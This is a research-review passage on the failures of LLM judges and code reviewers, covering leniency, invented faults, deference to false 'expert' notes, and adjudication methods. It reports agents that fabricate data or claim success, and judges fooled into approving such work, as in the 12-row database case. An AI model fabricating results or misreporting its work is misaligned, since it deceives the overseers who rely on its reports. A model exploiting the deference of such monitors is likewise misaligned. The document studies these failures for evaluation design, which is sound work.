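### Missing a requirement

In code, many wrong approvals happen because the reviewer doesn't notice what the code does. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* reports a manual check of 15 wrong approvals from each of eight models, all released in 2024 or earlier. In 37% of the cases, the judge missed wrong behavior, such as code omitting a null check that the description explicitly asked for. In another 32%, the judge didn't know that the function needed certain objects defined elsewhere. In 27%, the requirement was ambiguous.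 So in more than half of the cases, the reviewer probably lacked information it needed, and being stricter would not have supplied it.

The same models were much better at spotting planted bugs. GPT-4-turbo approved half of the Java functions that failed their tests. But when the researchers put a single small bug into functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had correctly approved, each model rejected at least 88% of the altered versions. A test set made only of planted bugs can therefore underestimate how often a reviewer approves flawed work.

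One likely reason for leniency is that the reviewer never checks the requirements one by one. A reviewer of `total_sales` could confirm that the function adds up sales and returns 0 for an empty period, then approve it without checking the last day. The many accepted but incomplete computer tasks fit this explanation. Sun and colleagues counted the errors that judges miss and suggest telling the judge to verify completion explicitly, but they haven't tested whether this helps.

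### Trusting a confident account

A reviewer may also believe what the author says about the work. Sun and colleagues found that withholding the log of the agent's reasoning and actions from the judge lowered its accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of its verdicts. Changing which screenshots the judge saw moved accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5–7% of the verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness did. They conclude that judges rely on the agent's own account, so a confident claim of success can fool them.

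This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Removing only the reasoning and keeping the actions lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, so most of the useful information was probably in the agent's actions rather than its explanations. Accuracy also fell when the log was missing, and Sun and colleagues don't report whether false approvals became rarer. A better test would change only the closing claim and keep the rest of the record the same.

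Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, took pairs of document summaries with the same content, rewrote one in a more assertive tone, and asked a judge to choose the better one. The assertive version's share of the choices rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Telling the judge to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing raised the increase to 8 to 14 points. Making the judge first write notes with quoted evidence, then score from those notes alone, reduced it to at most 2 points. The judges were five small open models choosing between summaries, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the effect on a strong reviewer's approvals is uncertain.

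### Noticing a defect and excusing it

In Anthropic's account, the evaluator that talked itself into approving faulty work was a separate agent from the one that wrote the code. Phoenix (2026), in *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design*, names the engineer as Prithvi Rajasekaran and says the lesson is that separating generation from evaluation is far easier than making a generator critical of its own work. That may be right, but separation alone did not stop the evaluator from dismissing the faults it found.

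*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* counted many approvals that named a concern, but neither it nor the previous account shows why a reviewer plays down a problem it has noticed. One possible cause is that the prompt already indicates what the answer should be, which researchers can manipulate directly.

### When an earlier verdict is in the prompt

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave judges a false note about work that they could inspect by running code, querying databases and opening files. Each judge first assessed a record of an agent's task three times without the note. It then assessed the record three more times with a note contradicting its majority verdict. The note stated that a domain expert had already reviewed the record and was confident that the agent had met all the requirements, or that it had left some unmet.

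In one task, an agent had to analyze a company database with about 300,000 employees, but it instead created its own tables with 12 rows and analyzed those. Without a note saying the work was complete, the judge made 30 tool calls, counted the rows in the real tables, and rated the work 25% complete. With the note, the judge made 11 calls and never queried the real tables, although it had seen them in a list. It noticed that the agent seemed to have made up its data, but called this the "only minor concern" and rated the work 95% complete.

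Brown and colleagues counted the verdicts that were correct without the note but wrong with it. The totals below are summed across their five sets of tasks.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) |

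The most accurate judge was also the easiest to mislead, so a good score on an ordinary test doesn't guarantee resistance to a false note. Sonnet's result may look better than it should, because Sonnet produced the agent records in two of the sets, including the largest, and Brown and colleagues suspect that it favored its own work. The share of correct verdicts overturned in a single set ranges from 3% for Sonnet on bug fixes to 77% for Qwen on database tasks, though the latter figure is based on only 47 correct verdicts.

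In four of the five sets, a false claim of failure did more damage than a false claim of success. The exception was SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software fixes, where claims of success overturned 36% of correct rejections and claims of failure overturned 21% of correct approvals. Brown and colleagues suggest that the judge may find it harder to reject work with passing tests, and that the models may have seen this benchmark in training. SWE-Bench Verified is also the set closest to code review, so false claims of success are probably a greater concern there than the overall pattern implies.

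Even a weak hint overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the expert's note. The hint's writer said they had "only skimmed" the record and thought the agent might not have finished, or that it might have. In further tests on Sonnet with claims of failure, a note that asserted errors had a much larger effect than one that asked the judge to check for them. A claim from a domain expert also had a larger effect than one from an earlier model judge.

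More investigation doesn't seem to solve the problem. Three models classified the overturned verdicts and attributed 67–75% of those from the two Claude judges to deference, where the judge investigated as before, stated the right conclusion, and then went along with the note. The Claude judges were also somewhat more likely to flip when they took more turns, although that could be because harder cases take longer.

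Brown and colleagues tried several remedies on Sonnet. When they added a line warning that any earlier review might be unreliable and telling the judge to reach its own conclusion, the note overturned 5% of correct verdicts, down from 18%. It also corrected fewer wrong verdicts, 12% instead of 30%. With a checklist that required specific evidence for every requirement, the note still overturned 16% of correct verdicts.

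In a review loop, such notes can easily arise without bad intent. A coding agent may write "all requirements met" in its description of a change, or the prompt may include the approval from an earlier round. A team can measure the effect by running its reviewer on the same flawed artifacts with and without the note and counting the approvals that occur only with it. It probably makes sense to give the reviewer the facts behind an earlier verdict, such as test output, but not the verdict itself.

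### Lenient on some tasks and strict on others

These results seem to conflict with Jin and Chen's, in which GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of correct short functions and approved almost no buggy ones, but the tasks are very different. A short function and its description fit on one screen, and a reviewer can always think of an unusual input to object to. In a long record, the reviewer has to search for where something went wrong, and if it finds nothing, it naturally approves.

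Jin and Chen's models saw all the code they had to judge, while the judges in *OSReward* saw a text log and only the last few screenshots of a task that could take 100 steps. A missing file or an unsaved setting may never appear in those screenshots, but the record does contain the agent's statement that it finished.

The wording of the task could also push a reviewer toward approving or objecting. Jin and Chen asked whether code met its description, which invites the model to look for mismatches. Jain and colleagues asked whether a teaching assistant's comment was valid, which may invite the model to look for a way it could be. The studies also used different models, so comparing them doesn't show how much each difference affected the results.

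The same model and prompt can be lenient on one programming language and strict on another. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, GPT-4-turbo was lenient on Java, approving 50% of the wrong functions and rejecting 28% of the correct ones, but strict on Python, where it approved 35% of the wrong functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones. The paper doesn't explain the reversal, and these results don't show that the model is lenient or strict overall. A team that reviews code in both languages would need to measure both error rates separately for each.

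## Finding out whether a reviewer objects to faults that are not there

A reviewer that almost never approves flawed work may still be useless, because it may object to nearly everything. To find out, a tester gives it artifacts believed to be correct and reads the reason for each rejection. Counting the rejections isn't enough, because some will be for faults the reviewer invented and others for real faults the tester overlooked, which are a problem with the test.

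### Checking that the correct artifacts are correct

Testers usually call a function correct if it passes its tests, but the tests may be wrong or too weak. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* used CoderEval, a set of 460 Java and Python problems with reference solutions and tests. The researchers first ran the reference solutions and found 59 that failed their own tests. They also tried functions that did nothing or returned a fixed value such as `null`, and these passed the tests for 27 more problems. They dropped all 86 problems, almost a fifth of the set. Even so, when they later read a sample of the rejections they had counted as wrong, they found that a few were right because the function had a bug that the tests missed.

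A team could test a reviewer on changes to the team's own code that have good tests and have been in use for months without needing a fix. This is weaker evidence of correctness than a formal proof, so some of the reviewer's objections are still likely to be right.

### Pairs of correct and buggy functions

Jin and Chen built the most detailed study of false rejections from three sets of short Python tasks. For HumanEval, they used an existing version that pairs each correct solution with a buggy one. For MBPP, a larger set of simple tasks, they took the beginnings of buggy functions from another collection and completed them with the rest of the correct solution. QuixBugs contains buggy versions of classic algorithms and their corrections. The three sets have more than 700 tasks, each with a correct and a buggy function, which makes more than 1,400 functions.

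The table shows how often each model rejected a correct function when asked only for a yes or no.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 35.9% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.7% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 58.5% | 40.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 74.7% | 52.5% |

All five models are now old. Four came out in 2024 or early 2025, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. The rates are weak evidence about current models, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected more correct MBPP functions than GPT-4o did.

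Every model did worse on MBPP than on HumanEval. MBPP descriptions are often a single sentence, which leaves a lot open to interpretation. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a reference solution may follow only one of several reasonable readings of its requirement, so some rejections of reference solutions are probably disagreements about what the task was.

### The reasons models gave

Jin and Chen also ran two prompts that asked for an explanation, which produced 4,190 rationales for rejecting correct code. They sorted each rationale by its main reason into one of 12 categories, and four of these contain 87.2% of the rationales.

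To illustrate the four, suppose someone has fixed line 7 of `total_sales` to read `first_day <= day <= last_day`. The function is now correct, and the examples below are invented objections to it.

| Reason | Share of rationales | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | "The loop does not add up the amounts correctly." |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | "The function must raise an error if `first_day` is later than `last_day`." |
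| Boundary error | 13.2% | "`day <= last_day` counts one day too many." |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | "The function should return the number of sales, not their total." |

The other categories include imagined runtime errors, stricter input types than the requirement mentions, extreme edge cases, rounding, and, rarely, complaints about speed or style. When these models rejected correct code, they nearly always claimed that it did the wrong thing.

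The largest category, logic error, covers almost half of the rationales and is the least informative. It includes any broad claim that the algorithm is wrong or lacks a step, and Jin and Chen note that such claims often come without an input that would show the failure. Labelling a rationale a logic error therefore adds little beyond the fact that the model was wrong.

The shares also depend heavily on MBPP. The published rejection rates imply that about three-quarters of the rationales concern MBPP functions, and one function could contribute up to ten rationales, from five models under two prompts. In a test with longer requirements, reviewers might well add fewer requirements of their own and make fewer misreadings.

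A model's rationale may also not be the cause of its rejection. The fullest prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the model may have been defending an answer it had already given. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether explanations supported their verdicts. It found 61 contradictions among its own responses, and 93% of these were rejections whose explanations described the code as acceptable. That is a small number of cases, but it is hard to see how the stated reasons could have caused those rejections.

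*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge* compared 15 wrong rejections from each of eight models with the code to find out what caused them. In 33% of the cases, the model criticized statements that weren't in the function or reported a requirement as missing when the function met it. In another 19%, it misunderstood what a statement did. Six of the models were small open models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. These shares are therefore a poor guide to how often a strong reviewer today would invent a line of code.

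### Why a reviewer invents a fault

A reviewer that gets only a diff may report a missing check that exists in another file. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, began by giving a model a diff and a rough prompt. The model produced a flood of vague suggestions, including syntax errors that didn't exist and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. Because a diff shows only parts of a file, a bracket that closes outside those parts could look like a syntax error, but Cloudflare doesn't report what caused these comments or how many there were. It then switched to specialized reviewers that could read the source files, but this changed too many things at once to isolate the cause.

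Trębacz and colleagues provide better evidence. In their experiment, GPT-5 raised fewer false alarms when it could read the repository and run code, which shows the combined effect of the two. However, when the CoderEval researchers repeated their analysis on 138 functions that depended only on the standard library, the judges were no more accurate. Missing context therefore can't be the main cause of false rejections for short functions. It probably matters much more for a small change to a large codebase, where most of the relevant code is outside the diff.

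Jin and Chen's models could not run the functions, so every claim about a crash or a wrong total was a prediction. The benchmark tests show that many of these predictions were wrong. A reviewer that could run code might still make such errors, because it would first have to decide that a suspicion was worth testing.

Jin and Chen suggest that models treat the frequency of boundary mistakes in general as proof that the code they are reviewing has one. That fits both the boundary claims in their data and Cloudflare's error-handling comments, but it is conjecture. A tester could check it by showing the reviewer the same functions with and without a safeguard. If the reviewer recommended adding the safeguard about equally often in both cases, its advice would not depend on whether the code already had one.

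One experiment does show that harmless changes to correct code can make a model reject it. The CoderEval researchers took 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both approved and rewrote them without changing what they did, for instance by renaming a variable, swapping two independent statements or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about half. The paper doesn't report how often the models gave different verdicts on identical code, so some of these rejections could be random variation. Some of the rewrites inserted useless statements, which might reasonably make a reviewer suspicious.

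Asking for an explanation and a fix also made most of Jin and Chen's models reject more correct code.

### Objections that only look hallucinated

A reviewer can wrongly reject code even when its comment about the code is true. Here are three comments that are true of the corrected `total_sales` but don't justify rejecting it.

| Comment | Can it happen in use? | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| "Amounts of 0.1 and 0.2 add up to 0.30000000000000004." | Yes, if the shop stores amounts as floating-point numbers | Real fault outside the stated requirement |
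| "A sale with no `day` makes the function crash." | No, if the sales system always records a day | Fault that cannot occur in practice |
| "Line 9 would be shorter as `total += amount`." | Not relevant | Matter of taste |

Jin and Chen would count the rounding comment as a false rejection if the reviewer used it to reject the function, and their taxonomy has a category for it, "Precision Error". The requirement doesn't mention rounding, so rejecting the function for it would be wrong. But a shop that handles money might be very glad to read the comment, and a tester who labeled it a hallucination and tuned the reviewer to stop making it would remove useful feedback.

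Telling a real fault outside the requirement from an added requirement takes some judgment, and it helps to look at what the reviewer claims. In the objection about a backwards period, the reviewer claims that the function must do something that isn't in the requirement. In the rounding comment, the reviewer describes something that happens and makes no claim about the requirement. If the reviewer had written that the function "must use exact decimal arithmetic", the same concern would have become an added requirement.

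A crash on a record with no day is harder to classify, because the tester can't tell from the function and its requirement whether it could happen. The tester also has to look at where the sales come from. If another program might later call `total_sales` with incomplete records, the crash could still occur.

Counts of hallucinated comments depend on these distinctions. For *HalluJudge*, a study of automatic checks for such comments, Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 143 comments that Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5 had written on 97 merged pull requests at the software company Atlassian. People marked 32 of them (22%) as hallucinated. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be from 16% to 29%.

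Their definition is broad, though. It counts a comment as hallucinated unless the diff fully supports every claim in it. In their example, a change makes a program look up a user without waiting for the answer, and the reviewer warns that this exposes the database to SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. The diff contains no query, so it doesn't support the warning, but it also doesn't show whether the lookup service builds its queries safely elsewhere. The lack of support is a good reason not to post the warning, but the warning could still be true. The 22% may therefore include some correct remarks about code outside the diff, so it doesn't measure how often the three models made false claims.

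### Reviews of scientific papers

Reviewers of scientific papers also report errors that aren't there, and the rate depends a lot on the kind of error. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested 12 systems on 15 recent astrophysics preprints and 11 of those systems on 15 recent machine-learning preprints. They planted errors in some copies of each paper to measure detection and left one copy unchanged to count false alarms. A model extracted the clear complaints from each review of an unchanged copy, and a mix of model judges and programs classified each complaint as confirmed, false or ambiguous.

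Apart from two small open models, every system had fewer than 9% of its astrophysics complaints ruled false. In machine learning, the rate was below 10% for six of the remaining nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the other three, which were single models following a long, detailed prompt. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable than the rest. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical complaints were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of complaints about general issues such as inconsistencies. Mathematics accounted for half of all false complaints.

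There is some reason to doubt the low overall rates. An unchanged preprint has no planted errors, but it may have errors of its own. Skepthical, a reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built, made 106 complaints about the 15 astrophysics papers, and about three were ruled clearly false. Either the papers had many real problems or the judges accepted complaints too easily. The only human check covered one paper and the planted errors, not the false alarms.

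Skepthical's own mathematics module checked the mathematical complaints, so Skepthical's complaints had already been through the same kind of check before anyone scored them. This probably makes Skepthical look better than it should compared with the other systems. If the module makes mistakes, the 30% and 67% figures for mathematics are inaccurate too.

The false-alarm rate is a share of complaints, so it can mislead when a reviewer changes how much it reports. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 made 131 complaints about the machine-learning papers, 12 of them false (9%). With the detailed prompt, it made 69 complaints, 9 of them false (13%). The rate rose, but authors would have had fewer false complaints to deal with. For a reviewer that returns findings, a tester should report both the share that are false and the number of false findings per clean artifact.

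Zubeldia and colleagues also provide a weak test of whether running code prevents false objections. Claude Opus 4.7 with the detailed prompt had at least 11.5% of its machine-learning complaints ruled false. With the same prompt in Claude Code, a coding agent that can read files and run scripts, the same model had less than 10% ruled false and detected about as many planted errors. This is the expected result if running code helps, but the difference could be chance, or could arise because the agent was able to take several turns over a paper rather than one.

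Other tests of AI peer review don't measure false alarms. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems combined found 93. But combining their outputs also combines their false objections, which Litvak didn't measure, so we can't tell whether the 22 extra errors would be worth the additional reading.

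### Reviews of mathematical proofs

A proof can't be run like a program, so a reviewer's claim that a step doesn't follow is harder to refute. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested reviewers on 21 AI-written proofs of research-level problems, 11 judged valid and 10 invalid, mostly by mathematicians. Over three runs, GPT-5.4 rejected an average of 2.67 of the 11 valid proofs, and Codex 5.4, told to be strict and read sentence by sentence, rejected 3.67. Some of their objections were to gaps that didn't exist, and others were to conventions that specialists leave unstated. Sun doesn't count the two kinds separately.

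Sun's own system goes through a proof one step at a time and tries to write out the full reasoning for each. It accepted none of the invalid proofs, but it rejected three valid ones, slightly more than plain GPT-5.4. Sun attributes all three rejections to unstated conventions. Two of them concerned a matrix that the problem described as positive semi-definite. Strictly, such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, in which case the proofs would be dividing by zero. Specialists assume that the matrices in this area have positive diagonals. Like the objection about the sale with no day, this one is correct about the text but describes a case that doesn't arise in the field.

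In the third case, the system would not assume a property that specialists take the objects to have by default. It accepted the proof after Sun supplied the problem's initial conditions and a reference solution. This suggests that missing context caused the objection, although the reference solution may simply have revealed the answer.

Eleven valid proofs is a very small sample, and the problems are public. Sun discarded runs with signs that the model had found the published solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when asked to find flaws, and Sun suspects this was because it had been exposed to those solutions.

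Whether a judge is too strict or too lenient seems to depend on whether it checks a proof step by step or as a whole. *LemmaBench* (2026), a test of models on research-level lemmas, reports that judges that had to approve every step separately tended to reject proofs over imprecisions that people would consider insignificant. When the judges assessed whole proofs, people agreed with only 67% to 83% of their approvals, so they were too lenient.

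Rejecting valid proofs is the main weakness in some studies but not in others. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a set of advanced proofs with expert annotations, the models had more trouble rejecting invalid proofs than accepting valid ones. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader based on OpenAI's older o3 model erred about equally in both directions, scoring proofs more than a point too high in 10.8% of cases and more than a point too low in 12.2%.

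Sometimes the requirement is wrong. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of judges on university-level proofs, includes a problem that asks for a proof of an "if and only if" statement that is false in one direction. Some solvers noticed and gave a counterexample, and the judges marked them down for not proving the statement. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview gave one such answer 0.9 out of 1, though it wrote that the answer's mathematics was better than the problem's. On another false statement, nearly every judge also gave 0.9 to solutions that invented algebraic facts to "prove" it.

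## Deciding whether a reported issue is real

A team needs better evidence than the reviewer's word before it acts on a finding. If it passes findings on unchecked, somebody else has to check them. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), an account of hunting for security flaws with AI agents, reports that the curl project closed its bug bounty (a program that pays for reports of flaws) after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

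Adjudication means deciding, with evidence beyond the reviewer's word, whether a finding is real. For a single finding, the cheap steps should come first:

1. Restate the finding as a claim that could turn out to be false.
2. Check that the cited code exists and does what the finding describes.
3. Look for an input that would show the fault.
4. Run the code on that input and compare the result with the requirement.
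5. Label the finding as confirmed, refuted, real but unimportant, or undecided.

### From a comment to a label

Comment 1 on `total_sales`, that line 7 leaves out sales made on `last_day`, is almost a testable claim. It only needs an input and the actual and expected results, such as the call for days 1 to 3 that returns 30 instead of 60.

Comment 6, that totals may come out a little low for some periods, doesn't name a period, so the tester has to find one. A short script can try them all:

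```python
sales = [{"day": 1, "amount": 10},
         {"day": 2, "amount": 20},
         {"day": 3, "amount": 30}]

for first in range(1, 4):
    for last in range(first, 4):
        expected = sum(s["amount"] for s in sales
                       if s["day"] in range(first, last + 1))
        actual = total_sales(sales, first, last)
        if actual != expected:
            print(first, last, actual, expected)
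```

The function gives a wrong total for all six periods because each has a sale on its last day. Comment 6 therefore describes a real defect, although a reader couldn't tell that from its wording.

The reviewer could do some of this checking itself. Jin and Chen suggest making it cite the exact clause of the requirement that the code violates and give an input with the resulting output. They also suggest separating possible risks from confirmed violations. They based this advice on their error analysis and didn't test it separately.

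One run is enough to check a claim about a particular input. If the claim is that some input causes a crash, one crash confirms it, but no number of successful runs refutes it. When no run crashes, the label for such a claim should be "unconfirmed" rather than "false".

| Label | Evidence | Example from `total_sales` |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A run gives a result that the requirement rules out | Comment 1, sales missing on the last day |
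| Refuted | A run or the code contradicts the claim, or the requirement doesn't contain the demand | Comment 2, the crash on an empty list |
| Real but unimportant | The claim is true, but nobody would need the change | Comment 4, the shorter way to write line 9 |
| Undecided | The available evidence doesn't settle it | A crash on a sale with no day, when nobody knows whether such sales exist |

Without a label for undecided cases, a tester has to guess, and can easily mistake a failure to reproduce a fault for a refutation. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese technology company Tencent handles this. Two people review a warning in turn, and if they can't reach a conclusion, they mark it unresolved and pass it to more senior reviewers.

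### Checking a comment against the diff

A script can check whether the file, line and function in a finding exist, but checking whether the code does what the finding describes requires reading it. In an example from Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, a Java change logged the length of a header, and the reviewer recommended calling `isPresent()` on the result of `getHeader`, as if it were an `Optional` (a wrapper for a value that may be missing). But the new code called `.length()` directly on that result, so it was ordinary text, which has no `isPresent()` method. The reviewer may have confused its type with the return type of the surrounding function.

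Their tool, HalluJudge, has a model do this reading. The model receives the diff and one comment, and scores the comment from 0 (the diff supports every claim) to 4 (the diff supports none of it or contradicts it). It needs no human-written comment for comparison. On the 143 labeled comments from Atlassian, the best of four prompts told the model to argue that the comment was supported, argue that it wasn't, match each claim to lines of the diff, and consider what would need outside context. With Gemini 3, this prompt's precision, recall and F1 were all 0.85. A simpler prompt that just asked for a score had an F1 of 0.82 and cost about $0.009 per check, about $0.005 less than the best prompt. The paper's abstract reports the best prompt's 0.85 alongside the simpler prompt's $0.009.

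It is hard to tell from the recall of 0.85 how many hallucinations the judge caught. Only 32 of the comments were hallucinated, so catching 27 would give a recall of 0.84 and catching 28 would give 0.88. The 0.85 must therefore be an average, probably over the hallucinated and the sound comments. If the average is weighted by the number of comments in each group, it is the same as accuracy, and a judge that called every comment sound would score 0.78.

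Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also compared HalluJudge with the reactions of developers, who had given a thumbs-up to 370 of 557 comments and a thumbs-down to the rest. The 67% agreement they report is the average of two rates: 69% of the comments that HalluJudge passed had a thumbs-up, and HalluJudge passed 65% of the comments with a thumbs-up. But 66% of all the comments had a thumbs-up, so those that passed were only slightly more likely to have one. These rates imply that filtering with HalluJudge would have hidden 35% of the comments that developers liked and about 42% of those they disliked. Developers' reactions are a poor measure of truth, because people also click out of politeness or taste. Still, these results give little support for using HalluJudge to decide which comments developers see.

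HalluJudge checks a finding only against the diff, so a failed check is a reason to investigate the finding further or hold it back, and to label it "undecided" until it has been investigated.

### Running the reviewer's own fix

If a reviewer proposes a fix, running it can help check whether the reported issue is real. When a reviewer rejects a program and offers a corrected one, Jin and Chen's Fix-guided Verification Filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. The two versions' results can combine in four ways.

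| Original | Fix | What the filter does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Approves the original, because the fix was unnecessary | The reviewer adds a check for an empty list |
| Passes | Fails | Approves the original, because the fix broke it | The reviewer changes a correct `<=` to `<` |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection | The reviewer changes a faulty `<` to `<=` |
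| Fails | Fails | Falls back on the benchmark's tests and asks the reviewer again, up to twice, then keeps the rejection if nothing is resolved | An extra test demands an error for a backwards period, and neither version raises one |

The table below gives average error rates for the five models under the prompt that asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix.

| Test set | False rejections before | After | False approvals before | After |
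|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

False approvals rose a little because some buggy programs pass the tests. Jin and Chen saw this most on QuixBugs, whose tests are often shallow. But the small changes are partly noise. Gemini's false approval rate on HumanEval fell from 7.8% to 6.4%, even though the filter reconsiders only rejections and so can't reduce false approvals.

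The large drop in false rejections is partly a result of the experiment's design. The correct programs are the benchmark's own solutions, which should pass its tests, so running those tests without a reviewer would have cleared nearly all of them. A team reviewing a new feature usually has no such tests, and if it did, it would have run them before asking for a review.

Comparing the original code with the fix is more useful in practice because it doesn't require a full set of tests. If both give the same results on every input a tester tries, the finding probably doesn't affect behavior. If the results differ on an input, the tester can check which one the requirement calls for. For example, a reviewer might object that `total_sales` must raise an error for a backwards period. The original returns 0 and the fix raises an error, but the requirement calls for 0, so the objection is wrong.

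### When the test is wrong

If the tester misreads "through `last_day`" as stopping the day before and writes `range(first, last)` in the script above, the faulty function passes for every period and comment 1 looks refuted. The corrected function fails, which seems to confirm that the reviewer hallucinated the boundary error. More runs won't expose the mistake, because each run repeats the same misreading.

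The fix-guided filter has the same weakness. If the reviewer wrongly says the code must raise an error for a backwards period, GPT-4o may write a test for that error. The original code then fails the test and the fixed code passes, so the filter keeps the wrong rejection. Jin and Chen limit the extra tests to what the task description and its examples support, which should make this less common.

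It therefore helps to check the expected result against the requirement before running anything, preferably with someone who hasn't read the finding. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes a system with a similar step. The system writes tests for machine-learning libraries, and when a test fails, a model assumes that the library has no bug and examines whether the test's expected result is valid. Because the checker is also a language model, it may repeat the mistake of the model that wrote the test.

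A test can also accept only one particular solution. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turns comments by human reviewers into tests. A coding agent revises the code according to an AI reviewer's comment, and the comment counts as useful if the revised code passes the test. One test checks whether the source code contains the word `TextField`. The AI reviewer had suggested raising a maximum length instead, so its comment failed. This may be a fair way to check whether the human and AI reviewers asked for the same change, but it can't show that the AI reviewer's finding was false. A test used to decide whether an issue is real should check what the program does.

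Agarwal describes a third kind of faulty test. A script meant to demonstrate a leak in wolfSSL, a cryptography library, picked up a value that the script itself had computed, so it reported success without showing anything about the library. The procedure now requires such scripts to measure the target's behavior.

### Ten reviewers and one test

Agarwal's account also shows how badly reviewers can go wrong when they only reason about code. In a first campaign with more than 80 agents, the reviewers reported a flaw in how OpenSSL, a cryptography library that much of the internet relies on, decrypts messages in a format called CMS. The alleged flaw was a Bleichenbacher padding oracle, which an attacker exploits by sending many altered versions of an encrypted message. If the recipient's responses reveal which versions decrypt to correctly formatted data, the attacker can gradually work out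 the secret.

Ten agents assigned to check the finding, including an arbiter from a stronger tier of models, all confirmed it. (Agarwal sometimes says that all 80 or more agents endorsed the flaw, but the detailed account mentions only these ten.) Then an agent that had not seen the earlier discussion compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker would have learned nothing.

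All ten agents that confirmed the issue made the same mistake. They assumed that correct formatting meant OpenSSL had recovered the real message key. This is true of the original message, but an altered message that happens to have correct formatting produces a wrong key. That key then fails a later integrity check, which looks the same from outside as incorrect formatting.

Agarwal then made a test mandatory and, over several campaigns, developed a procedure in which some agents try to disprove each finding. In its final form, one agent first argues that a finding is real and two argue that it isn't. The two opponents see only the claim, so the advocate's reasoning can't sway them. The finding survives if neither opponent refutes it from the code and the advocate describes a plausible attack. A second round has two advocates and three opponents, who receive different amounts of background.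 The test and a critique by a model from another company follow.

The procedure rejected about 135 of 171 candidate findings, or 79%, but nobody established how many of the rejected findings were false, so this rate doesn't measure accuracy. There is better evidence for the findings it kept. Maintainers and standards bodies accepted many of them, and four received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws. But Agarwal worked alone, changed the procedure along the way and never tested it with one part removed, so the instruction to refute may have contributed less than the tests or Agarwal's own expertise.

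At least one of the rejections was wrong. The agents unanimously dismissed an overflow in lcms2, a color-management library, because triggering it seemed to require a 174 MB file that no attacker could plausibly deliver. Agarwal overrode them, and another agent assigned to search for different dimensions found a 4.8 KB trigger. The flaw became one of the four CVEs. Telling agents to refute a finding encourages them to stop searching too early for an input that triggers it, and Agarwal didn't measure how many other real flaws the procedure rejected.

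### What a vote is worth when errors are shared

If reviewers made mistakes independently, agreement among ten of them would be very strong evidence. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how far language models are from this independence. They formed each jury by asking one model several times, with some randomness, which of two answers was better, and taking the majority vote.

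They describe the dependence with a correlation ρ. At ρ = 0 the errors are independent, and at ρ = 1 the judges are always right or wrong together. Let p be the accuracy of a single judge. Each case has its own probability q that a vote is correct, and q follows a beta distribution with parameters

α = p × s and β = (1 − p) × s, where s = 1/ρ − 1.

The average of q is p. When ρ is high, q is close to 0 or 1 for most cases, so nearly all the judges get a case right or nearly all get it wrong. The jury's accuracy is the probability that most of its votes are correct.

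For five judges who are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| | Independent errors | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 94.2% | 80.7% |
| All five are wrong | 0.03% | 10.8% |
| A unanimous verdict is wrong | 0.1% | 13.5% |

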